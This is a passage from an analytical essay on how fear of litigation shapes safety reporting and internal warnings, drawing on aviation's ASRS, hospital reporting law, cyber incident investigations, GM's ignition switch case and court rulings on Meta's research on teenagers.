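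*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that the system received 1,464 reports in its first three months, and that more than 99% of them identified the sender. Few people would have signed a report of their own mistakes if they had expected NASA to pass it on.

ASRS provides less evidence about the fear of being sued, because its waiver covers penalties imposed by the FAA, not damages claimed by passengers. Reynard pointed out that most incidents create no liability because nobody has been hurt. If someone has been hurt, the event may well count as an accident, and NASA can no longer protect the report. The system therefore leaves out the cases in which a lawsuit is most likely. Reynard also observed that crews who survive an accident often don't speak openly because of the potential consequences of admitting a mistake.

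Companies may also react differently from pilots. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study for the American nuclear regulator, recommended a similar scheme for nuclear plants but identified two difficulties. The nuclear regulator usually penalised the company that ran a plant, whereas the FAA usually penalised the individual pilot, so a waiver for employees would still leave the company open to penalties. There were also only 75 operating plants, each with the same operators every day, so colleagues and managers could easily guess who had written a report. Both difficulties would apply to many other industries with a few large firms.

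Airlines now also run their own reporting programmes, and NASA warns that worries about liability can distort these even when staff have some immunity. Regulators are still adding protections. In October 2026 the FAA issued an order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### What happened when the FAA narrowed immunity

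The original ASRS waiver was much more generous. If anyone involved in an incident reported it in time, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed abolishing the waiver while keeping reports anonymous.

Bond argued that guilty pilots were escaping punishment. Eisenbraun cites his figures, which show that the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 and that the waiver stopped it from taking another 116. Bond complained that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also doubted that the FAA was learning much that was new from NASA's reports.

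John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency itself was to blame for many of the blocked cases. In about 28% of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report. Burton attributed another 40% to faulty FAA equipment or procedures. Pilots' and controllers' organisations predicted that their members would stop reporting candidly if the waiver ended.

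The two sides compromised, and the new rules took effect on 1 July 1979. The waiver now covered only the person who filed the report, and the FAA denied it to people with earlier violations. The FAA also began to complete its investigations and record violations even when it could not impose a penalty. It made its promise not to use NASA's reports for enforcement a formal regulation.

The number of reports did not collapse. In March 1979 the chairman of the system's advisory committee put the total at 16,000. Cheaney and Billings's *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation* put it at more than 25,000 by about the autumn of 1980, and Finlayson and Ims put it at more than 32,000 about two years later. These totals allow a rough estimate of the yearly rate.

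| Period | New reports | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| First three months, April to July 1976 | 1,464 | 5,900 |
| April 1976 to March 1979 | 16,000 | 5,500 |
| March 1979 to about autumn 1980 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| About autumn 1980 to 1982 | 7,000 | 3,000 to 4,500 |

The totals are rounded and the later dates are approximate, so the table might not show a modest change in either direction, but it does seem to rule out the sudden fall that the critics had feared. Reporting may have slowed after 1980, but that could easily be because the government dismissed about three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike in 1981. Controllers had been sending in roughly half of the reports.

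The change may still have done harm even though the total stayed steady. Under the old rule, one report protected two pilots and a controller involved in the same incident, whereas the new rule required each of them to file separately. Eisenbraun predicted that this would keep the number of reports up but change what they contained. The system could have received as many reports as before, but about fewer incidents and with less information about other people's mistakes.

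An earlier American scheme may have fared worse. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near midair collisions. Eisenbraun writes that reports fell dramatically after the agency withdrew immunity, until it abandoned the project. His source was testimony by a leading opponent of Bond's plan. Finlayson and Ims, however, write that pilots had never had much confidence in the promised immunity. Both accounts fit the idea that people report less when they expect punishment, but neither gives figures for how much less.

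The contrast with 1979 may exist because pilots lost part of the waiver that year but kept their anonymity and still reported to NASA rather than to the FAA. ASRS received 94,302 reports in 2017 under broadly the same rules, according to AOPA. The FAA still offers only limited immunity and requires people to file within ten days.

### What hospital staff say

Hospital incident reports are more likely than altitude reports to involve someone who was hurt and may sue. Most of the evidence from hospitals comes from asking staff why they do not report, which is weaker evidence than comparing the number of reports before and after a legal change.

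A review of 110 articles found 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of litigation accounted for only 30 of these (4%), while the reporting process itself accounted for 110 (about 15%). This is a reason to doubt that fear of litigation is the main obstacle, and a hospital might gain more reports by simplifying its forms than by addressing that fear. But the review counted how often the literature mentioned each barrier, not how many reports each one prevented, so fear of litigation could still deter more people than the reporting process does.

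A survey of 291 Ethiopian health workers comes closer to measuring an effect. It found an odds ratio of 0.3, meaning that the odds of reporting incidents were about 70% lower among workers who feared legal penalties. If half of the workers without this fear reported incidents, about 23% of those with it would.

That is a large difference, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that fear caused it. People who did not report a mistake may cite the law because it sounds like a better excuse than being too busy. Fearful workers may also have stricter managers, who would discourage reporting regardless of the law. And the penalties Ethiopian staff face may differ from those nurses face in countries where a hospital's insurer usually pays the damages.

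In another survey, 59.2% of oncology staff worried about legal action. But worried staff may still report incidents, and may even report them more promptly if they think hiding a mistake would make their legal position worse. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare what worried and unworried staff did after similar incidents.

### The Patient Safety Act

Congress tried to reduce these fears with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a legal privilege for incident reports that hospitals and other healthcare providers collect for a patient safety organisation. These organisations are federally listed outside bodies that analyse reports from many providers.

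The Act also bars hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith, so it deals with both risks in the stairlift example, the company's risk in court and the engineer's risk at work. Patients can still use the medical record and question staff under oath.

The privilege does not cover documents that a hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. A judge can let prosecutors use a protected report if it contains evidence of a crime and they could not reasonably get that evidence elsewhere.

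Courts have struggled most with reports that serve two purposes. Many states require hospitals to record serious incidents, and a hospital may want to use the same document to meet that duty and to inform its patient safety organisation. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that the privilege did not cover an incident report that state rules required. Two years later, the court softened this position for hospitals that met their state duties another way.

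In 2004, Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, which overrode the state-law protection for hospitals' internal reviews. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the amendment also applied to records made before it passed, so staff who had written candidly because the law kept their reports confidential lost that protection. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the same court held that the federal privilege did not cover reports that Florida law required hospitals to make or keep.

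In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), another Florida case, a federal appeals court interpreted the privilege more broadly, holding that documents could remain privileged even if the hospital also used them for other purposes. A nurse in Florida would therefore find it hard to predict who might read her report. If nurses react as pilots who distrust the FAA do, that uncertainty could weaken the effect of the privilege even where it applies.

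Florida's amendment should offer a good test of whether disclosure discourages hospital reporting. Researchers could compare the change in internal reports after 2004 with the change in a state that kept its protections, excluding reports that state law already required, since staff had less choice about those. The amendment shows that legislators and voters can remove a privilege, but without such a comparison it is not evidence that staff reported less as a result.

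The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught raised a different fear. In 2017 Vaught, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of the sedative a doctor had ordered, and the patient died. Vaught promptly admitted the mistake. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

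The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage honest reporting. This was a prediction, but the Dutch experience makes it plausible because it also involved the criminal prosecution of staff for a mistake at work. The two cases differ, however. People would have known about the death of Vaught's patient without a voluntary report, whereas a hospital may never hear about a nurse who picks up the wrong drug and notices in time. Any drop in reporting would probably be in near misses, which staff can most easily leave unreported. Even the ASRS rules would not have protected a report like Vaught's, because they exclude accidents.

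### Why more reports need not mean more safety

The number of reports can change because people become more or less honest, because more or fewer things go wrong, or because the reports are counted differently. For example, after the US government dismissed the air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA repeatedly cited a falling number of near midair collisions as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that officials had never entered many of them in the national database.

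*Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987) reports that the FAA then revised its near-miss total for 1983 from 286 to 475, and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. Near misses had been rising all along, but the FAA found no statistical correlation between reported near misses and collisions. In 1985, pilots reported 758 near misses, while the number of midair collisions was the second lowest in 20 years. Reports did seem to rise with air traffic.

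The people who file voluntary reports are also not typical, and NASA cautions that its reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. A legal change can affect which incidents people report as well as how many. If immunity attracts mainly pilots who have broken a rule, the share of reports about broken rules will rise even if pilots are flying as carefully as before.

Denmark's figures on runway incursions show how hard it is to interpret counts of reported incidents. After the 2001 law, reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority began a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. Christensen presented this as a gradual improvement, and it may well have been one. But when the total number of reports halved in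 the 1990s, the authority took it as a sign that people had stopped reporting. The count alone isn't enough to show whether there were fewer incursions or people reported fewer of them. The campaign's success would be more certain if radar or controllers' logs had shown the same decline.

Compulsory reporting may also produce more reports but make them less informative. Reynard argued that people who report only because they must tend to give superficial answers, particularly if they distrust how the authorities will use them, while volunteers are more likely to explain why they made a mistake. If so, the compulsory part of Denmark's law may account for some of the increase in reports without adding as much to what the authority learned, though the law's promises of confidentiality and immunity should have encouraged fuller accounts.

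Bond complained in 1979 that a pilot who expects immunity from punishment may take less care. ASRS limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and by denying the waiver to people with a recent violation. We can't tell from the number of reports whether those limits are strict enough, because a careless pilot who files a form after every mistake adds to the total.

Reports make flying safer only if someone acts on them. In 1979 the ASRS advisory committee acknowledged that the system had not yet caused significant changes in the organisations that run American aviation, although the committee had found many smaller benefits. One of these came after a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot was worried about the mountains and had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. The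 pilot's report was the second of its kind that NASA had received about the airport. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

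## How does the fear of lawsuits change who is told about a risk?

The pilot's report about Las Vegas was useful because it reached an agency that could change the procedure. Inside a company, fear of lawsuits can stop a warning from reaching anyone who can act on it. Lawyers may restrict the warning to a few people (compartmentalisation) or advise the company not to write it down.

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers run many of the investigations that follow an attack. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues carried out 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how attackers got in. They spoke to lawyers at 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check. They did not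 interview companies' general counsel, so their account of what happens inside companies comes largely from outsiders.

### From the first phone call to the missing report

Suppose attackers steal customer records from a retailer. The retailer calls the emergency number on its insurance policy, which often reaches a law firm rather than the insurer. The law firm then hires a forensic company, usually under a contract that the retailer also signs.

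Many lawyers prefer a forensic company that has never worked for the client, because a judge is then more likely to accept that its job was to support legal advice. Such a company also has no past failures of its own to hide. But it has to learn the client's network while the attackers may still be inside.

The lawyers then decide who may talk to whom. Most of those interviewed kept important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Engineers who knew the systems best joined calls to answer questions, and the lawyers often asked them to leave afterwards. Investigators could usually deal directly with the retailer's staff on routine matters such as access to logs, but lawyers wanted to be present when anyone discussed mistakes. Investigators had a commercial reason to accept these limits, since a few law firms control much of the work. One investigator said that new case managers learn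 to pay more attention to the lawyer than to the company under attack.

Investigations used to end with a written report on how the attackers got in and how to keep them out. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Some clients received a few slides, a timeline or a lawyer's summary instead, and others had only a conversation.

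Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer asked investigators to leave out adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Some lawyers worried most about recommendations. One explained that investigators might list nine improvements, of which the client would make only three. If one of the other six would have prevented the next attack, the list would help the next claimant. The stairlift engineer's memo created the same problem.

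Several lawyers were least likely to ask for a written report when the client's security had been very poor, so the companies with the most to learn were the least likely to have one. These lawyers were more likely to want a report when an attack had succeeded despite good defences.

### Why judges' rulings made lawyers more cautious

In 2019 attackers stole data on 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired a law firm, and together they hired the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm, which shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and dozens of technical staff. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report.

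The court held that the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had Mandiant on retainer before the attack and first paid it from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The court also treated the report's wide circulation as evidence that it served a business purpose, so sharing the findings with engineers who could use them weakened the bank's claim to withhold the report from its customers.

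The ruling makes sense if companies will write such reports even without legal protection. But the interviews suggest that many companies stopped. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of their investigations had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at least three-quarters now did not. This is one person's recollection, but several other lawyers also named the case as a reason for avoiding reports, and investigators agreed that reports had become rarer.

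Other rulings have made the outcome hard to predict. In 2021 a court in Washington ordered Clark Hill, a law firm that had been attacked, to hand over a report it had shared with its IT staff and the FBI. The same year, a court in Maryland protected IBM's work for the hotel chain Marriott after an attack, even though IBM had also worked for Marriott before the attack and its report included security recommendations. The judge accepted that the new work was separate from the earlier work.

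The retailer Target had found another solution after a 2013 attack. It ran one investigation that it accepted claimants could see and another for its lawyers, and a court protected the second from disclosure. None of Schwarcz and colleagues' interviewees recommended copying this. Card industry rules already required Target to commission the first investigation, so it had to pay for only one more.

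The pressure towards secrecy has continued, in America and elsewhere. In *McClure v Medibank* (2025), an Australian court ordered the health insurer Medibank to hand over three reports by the consultancy Deloitte, because legal advice was not their dominant purpose. Deloitte had reported directly to Medibank's board, and Medibank had told the public that it was following Deloitte's recommendations. *Privilege Under Fire*, a commentary on the case by the American law firm Baker Donelson, expected an appeal. It advises companies to share legal reports only with people who directly support the lawyers, and to discuss next steps and the effects of an attack orally until the findings are firm. It also suggests separate teams for legal and technical work, much like Target's.

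### What the engineers lose

A spoken briefing may be enough for a simple fault, but one investigator pointed out that a company may need to block 7,000 internet addresses, which nobody can usefully read out over the phone. The person who hears the briefing may also leave before the company finishes the repairs. IT managers told to improve security also have no written report from an outside expert to show the executives who control the budget.

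Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, or that they could summarise the important points themselves. Investigators said that lawyers often made mistakes when they passed on technical advice, and some lawyers agreed. One lawyer said that spoken reports covered about half of what a client needed and usually reached very few people. A later section covers ways to keep engineers better informed without giving up legal protection.

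Other companies also lose, because insurers almost never receive the written findings of investigations they have paid for and so struggle to work out which defences prevent attacks. One underwriter who had overhauled their company's approach to ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, admitted relying on personal understanding instead of data. Insurers have partly accepted going without the findings because they also pay the damages if a customer loses in court.

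*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, predicts that AI companies will hide forensic findings in the same way. It recommends that insurers encourage or require structured reports before settling major claims, and that governments change discovery rules so that companies have less reason to hide what they learn. The prediction is plausible, but it is based on experience in cyber insurance, not on a comparable study of AI incidents.

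Interviews can show that these practices exist and why people follow them, but not how common they are or whether they cause later attacks, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing later attacks on companies with and without written reports would not be enough to show cause either, because lawyers prefer to commission reports for companies with good security, which would probably suffer fewer attacks anyway. A better test would be to follow companies with similar defences whose law firms differ in how readily they commission written reports.

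Fear of lawsuits may be only part of the explanation. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and judges dismiss many of the resulting suits before discovery begins. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that specialist law firms may exaggerate the danger because doing so keeps them in charge of a profitable business. If so, changing the law might affect their habits less than expected.

### Tests before an attack

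Companies also hire experts to look for weaknesses before anything has gone wrong, but legal protection for this work is much weaker. A company can rarely claim that it was preparing for a lawsuit over an attack that had not happened, and a routine security check is not legal advice. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold its audits from 2013 and 2014, a court ordered it to produce them, even though Premera had assigned its lawyers to supervise them.

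The people the researchers interviewed generally thought that the benefit of finding a weakness through these tests far outweighed the small chance that a claimant would later use the results. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022), an early account of the project, raised the possibility that legal fear would do the most damage to these tests, but the interviews mostly suggested otherwise.

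Lawyers still changed how the results were written up. Some removed dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines, and one told a forensic company to leave an especially bad assessment as a draft. The next section covers a dispute over lawyers' changes to Meta's internal research, which raises similar concerns.

This finding may be too optimistic. Lawyers and investigators mostly meet companies that have decided to pay for a test, and a company that decided against one would have had little reason to call them. Its general counsel might know about the decision, but the researchers did not interview general counsel.

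### General Motors and the ignition switch

Security investigators usually arrive after the harm, but at General Motors (GM), warnings circulated for years while people were still driving the cars. GM took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million vehicles with ignition switches that could slip out of position on the road, shutting off the engine and stopping the airbags from inflating. GM linked the fault to at least 13 deaths.

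In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired one of its outside law firms, to investigate its fatal ignition switch flaws. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

GM engineers knew that the ignition switch turned too easily and that cars were stalling. One called it the "switch from hell" (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014), and GM rejected possible fixes as too expensive. But for years the engineers did not realise that a slipping switch also disabled the airbags. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee that considered changes to the car and included engineers from many specialities so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected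 another.

A 2007 police report on a crash linked the airbags' failure to the ignition being off, and GM had a copy in its files. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that the company's lawyers and engineers working on airbag cases did not learn of the report until a few months before Valukas finished his investigation.

Some GM lawyers received warnings that the company might have to pay punitive damages and failed to heed them, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Valukas found that Mary Barra, the chief executive, and other top executives did not know about the switch until December 2013. ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, an article for in-house lawyers, suggests one reason the warnings were not passed on: junior lawyers tend to follow the ordinary chain of command unless they are nearly certain there is a problem.

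A clearer sign of legal caution is that GM left the word "stall", which staff regarded as a "hot" word, out of a bulletin it sent dealers about the switch. The omission made a mechanic whose customer complained of stalling less likely to recognise the problem. GM may have been worried about regulators as well as lawsuits, because a bulletin that described a safety defect would have invited questions about why it had not recalled the cars.

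Some employees also told the investigators that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers did not want them to. The investigators found no evidence of an order banning notes. The staff may have misunderstood advice about careful writing, or picked up the habit from colleagues. An unwritten belief can be harder to correct than a formal rule, because there is no order for anyone to withdraw.

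Valukas found it almost impossible to establish who had decided what, and missing notes would have made that harder. But missing notes cannot explain why nobody used the police report, which was already in writing. Much of the failure looks like ordinary bad management. Staff heard both that cost was irrelevant to safety and that "cost is everything", many were overworked after job cuts, and one committee after another passed the problem on. Fear of lawsuits probably made these weaknesses worse, but there is little sign that it caused the engineers' central mistake about the airbags.

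The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed Valukas's account, which blamed incompetence and delay instead of a deliberate cover-up. It wrote to him that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges, and accused him of omitting documents which showed that GM's most senior managers had regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. If that is right, those managers had enough information to act, and compartmentalisation explains less of the delay than Valukas's findings suggest.

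### Can one email force a company to act?

The same fear of lawsuits might make a company more careful once a warning is in writing. This argument has circulated among people working on AI safety since 2023 as the "6D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". An employee who emails a manager about a danger creates proof that the company knew. Ignoring the danger then becomes more expensive, so the company has a stronger reason to deal with it.

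The earlier example of a product that might cause a $100m accident shows how this could happen. Doing nothing cost the company an expected $0.6m, so it did not test. Suppose an engineer now emails the chief executive about the danger, and the email helps claimants as much as a test record would. Claimants then win 80% of the time, and juries add $50m in punitive damages. Doing nothing now costs an expected $2.4m (2% × 80% × $150m). Testing and repairing the product still costs $1.9m in total, so the company does it.

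But the company would have been better off if the engineer had never sent the email. It raised the company's lowest possible cost from $0.6m to $1.9m, so a policy that discouraged such emails would have been worth up to $1.3m. Both effects can occur in the same company, with managers responding to the warnings they receive while lawyers try to reduce the number that reach them.

Some companies try to limit what their staff write. In a competition case against Google, the US Justice Department presented evidence that the company had trained employees to hold sensitive conversations in chats that deleted themselves after 24 hours. Google replied that the government had not lost any material information it needed. The case concerned Google's market power, not product safety, but the same practice would also delete safety warnings sent in such chats.

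The court cases offered in support of the 6D effect are weaker evidence than they first appear. In these cases, companies had to pay damages because they had ignored written warnings. This supports the claim that a written record makes a company more likely to lose in court, but none of the warnings made the company act in time. Successful warnings are harder to find because they prevent the accidents that would have led to lawsuits.

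A company can respond to the legal risk in an email without making anyone safer, as an anonymous anecdote from a railway engineer illustrates. Train drivers used to be able to choose how loudly to sound the horn. Then someone pointed out in an email that a driver could choose a volume that broke federal rules, and new trains got louder horns. The engineer thought this annoyed people living near the tracks and saved nobody.

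It is also unclear how much evidence an email adds to a conversation. If the stairlift engineer had only spoken to her manager, she could still have testified that she warned him, which would have been evidence of what the company knew. An email matters more when the manager says he cannot remember the conversation, or when the engineer has left and the claimant does not know whom to ask.

Who receives a warning probably matters more than its format. GM's lawyers received explicit warnings about punitive damages, and GM still took a long time to issue the recall. A warning is most likely to work if it names a specific fault and reaches someone with the authority and budget to fix it. In California, such a warning also carries the greatest risk of punitive damages.

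### When confidentiality helps

Lawyers have good reason to be careful about what investigators write, because early theories are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive learned that attackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in that way. Later analysis showed that the attack had begun before they compromised that computer. An email stating the first theory as fact could have misled a jury.

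Investigators can also go beyond their evidence. In one preliminary report, they accused a company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", a phrase that a claimant's lawyer would have wanted to quote. Security companies have a commercial motive to sound alarming, because frightened clients buy more services. Some lawyers complained of assessments covered in red warnings, and of standard lists of advice that included things the client had already done.

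Blackett argues in *On the Naughty List* (2021) that businesses could save money and careers by teaching staff how closely opponents in a lawsuit examine their messages. Even a company that would win may have to spend a great deal explaining a careless email. Confidentiality may also encourage people to speak frankly, as the Supreme Court assumed in *Upjohn*. An engineer who expects a claimant to read every word may describe a serious fault so cautiously that her colleagues miss its importance.

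These are better arguments for writing a report carefully than for not writing one. A final report can correct a mistaken early theory, and without one the early emails may be the only record. The risk of misleading a jury is also no reason for a company to withhold accurate findings from its own engineers, except that judges may remove their legal protection because the company shared them.

### Protecting the investigation but disclosing the facts

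Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that would cover a company's response to a cyberattack whether or not a lawyer took part. It would protect investigators' reports and messages between the company's engineers, and the company could show them to insurers, regulators and business partners without losing the protection. Lawyers would then have less reason to hire unfamiliar investigators or send engineers out of meetings.

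They also suggest a rule of evidence to protect companies that improve their security after a cyberattack. American courts already limit the use of repairs made after an accident as evidence that a company was at fault. A similar rule for cyberattacks would stop a claimant from arguing that a retailer must have been careless because it introduced stronger passwords the week after an attack.

The privilege would not cover tests done before an attack. Earlier proposals by the law professor Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, would have protected these too. Schwarcz and colleagues object that companies could then hide evidence of weak security by routing ordinary checks through consultants. They also found little sign that companies were avoiding pre-attack tests.

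On its own, the privilege would make it harder for victims to prove that a company had been careless, so the researchers would pair it with compulsory disclosure. One option is to extend a 2022 federal law to cover all severe attacks. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy companies and banks, to report certain attacks to the government, including the systems affected, the dates, the weaknesses the attackers used and the defences in place.

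That option would still let the company decide what to investigate, and evidence it never collected might be lost for good. A more ambitious version would therefore require separate, largely automatic collection of server logs, copies of disks and other raw evidence, which claimants could obtain in discovery. Software could turn some of this evidence into reports that claimants and regulators without technical expertise can understand. The payment card industry already does something similar by requiring a certified investigator to examine thefts of card data and share the findings.

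A claimant would be worse off than Capital One's customers, who obtained Mandiant's analysis of where the bank's defences had failed, because she would have to pay her own expert to draw conclusions from the raw evidence. But she would be better off than a claimant today who asks for a report and learns that the lawyers never allowed anyone to write one.

Even if test records are protected, a company can still save money by not testing. The proposal also avoids this weakness, because a company under attack usually has to investigate anyway to remove the attackers and restore its systems. The privilege only has to make the company willing to write down and share what it finds.

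A privilege that keeps reports out of court may not always persuade lawyers to share findings. Some lawyers withheld them because they feared that an insurer would refuse to pay the claim or raise the client's premiums, and the privilege would not stop an insurer from using a report for either purpose. Insurers could make payment conditional on receiving a report, but several people told the researchers that insurers had been reluctant to demand one for fear of losing customers.

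## Does liability stop adversarial testing, or encourage it?

The cybersecurity companies in the previous section mostly kept testing their defences, although lawyers toned down some of the results. But states, school districts and families have sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users, and have used the company's own studies of those users as evidence.

This research is related to adversarial testing but differs from it. A red team often works before release and may find a fault that engineers can fix, whereas Meta's researchers studied how a product that worked as intended affected its users. Their findings could be harder to act on, because the harm might come from a feature that keeps people on the app. But both kinds of work can create a record that the company knew of a danger, so Meta's experience suggests how other companies might react when their test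 results are used in court.

### Four documents about research on teenagers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers, then demanded them back as privileged. In August 2025 the District asked the court to rule that Meta could not withhold them.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the documents privately. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits on the same subject. In her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of 23 October 2025, she wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" their research in order to limit the company's potential liability.

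The District argued that Meta had given up its privilege when its president of global affairs denied, in a 2021 interview, that the company commissioned research and then buried results it disliked. The District also said that researchers had contradicted the documents when they testified under oath. Williams rejected the argument because nobody had revealed any specific legal advice. A company can therefore defend its research in public and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research confidential.

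Williams accepted a different argument, based on the crime-fraud exception. In the District of Columbia, the exception also covers misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system." She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, and gave the company seven days to hand over the documents.

Probable cause requires only reasonable grounds for a belief, and Williams noted that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta called the discussions routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

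### Why other courts kept the lawyers' advice private

Williams refused to reconsider her order on 5 January 2026. A week later, a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains the federal judge's reasoning from an opinion dated 5 June. The opinion's wording matches passages that lawyers had already quoted from the January order, so it may be the same ruling made public later.

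The federal judge agreed that the privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence. But he looked mainly at whether any evidence had been lost, while Williams had looked at the purpose of the advice.

| Documents | Judge Williams's description | The federal judge's findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing material that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government enforcers could use it. | Researchers discussed changing the proposal for a study but eventually kept the wording. Meta had produced seven versions of the study. |
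| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. | Researchers and lawyers discussed redesigning the study. Earlier versions of its documents still existed. |
| 4 | Researchers recounted legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. | Lawyers suggested edits and the slides changed, but Meta still had the earlier versions. |

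The judge ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that claimants could see what had changed. He assumed in his ruling that those versions existed, so he left the claimants free to try again if Meta did not produce them.

The two courts also applied different law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, points out that some courts require more than probable cause. It cites a federal appeals decision, binding on the California judge, that requires claimants to show that the exception more likely than not applies. The California judge also considered sworn statements in which employees denied destroying evidence. Williams had refused to consider such statements, according to the Chamber.

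A California state court agreed with the federal judge on 15 January. In the passage the Chamber quotes, the court held that a lawyer's advice on the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as the company does not destroy the evidence or conceal it in the lawsuit.

In May, state attorneys general tried again to obtain messages in which Meta's lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original slides but ruled that the messages were privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

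Meta meanwhile asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders, but the court refused on 16 July. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The refusal does not mean that the appeals court would have reached the same decision itself.

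The Chamber argued that Williams's reasoning could remove the privilege from ordinary legal work. Lawyers often review drafts to make sure nobody presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. That can make a claimant's case harder to prove, so a judge might call it obscuring liability. This is a reasonable objection to such a vague test. But Williams's description of the first two documents sounds less like correcting overstatements than like removing accurate findings to keep regulators from reading them.

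During a federal trial of four states' claims against Meta in August, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, could testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which the privilege does not cover. This approach could make the crime-fraud exception less important.

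She planned to assess each communication separately, and ruled that one document was protected because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media. Her approach is hard to reconcile with Kang's ruling on the slide deck. A state judge in Los Angeles had already restricted Sattizahn's testimony in another case, under California's different privilege rules.

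### What a company can still keep hidden

None of these courts let Meta withhold the research itself. Gonzalez Rogers gave the example of a researcher who changes a report because a lawyer told them to. Even if the lawyer's instructions are privileged, the researcher can usually testify about what the original report contained.

This protects claimants fairly well against edits. If a lawyer has a paragraph deleted, the claimants can find it in an earlier draft. But if a lawyer persuades the head of research to reject a study before anyone designs it, no draft exists. Under the California state court's ruling, the lawyer's advice would be privileged too. A company that worries about its research therefore has a reason to involve lawyers before a study begins.

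Williams's approach would make it riskier for lawyers to interfere with research, because the advice she ordered Meta to disclose included advice to block it. Lawyers might respond by interfering less, or by giving their advice in person. But spoken advice can still end up in writing. The four documents were messages in which researchers told each other what the lawyers had said.

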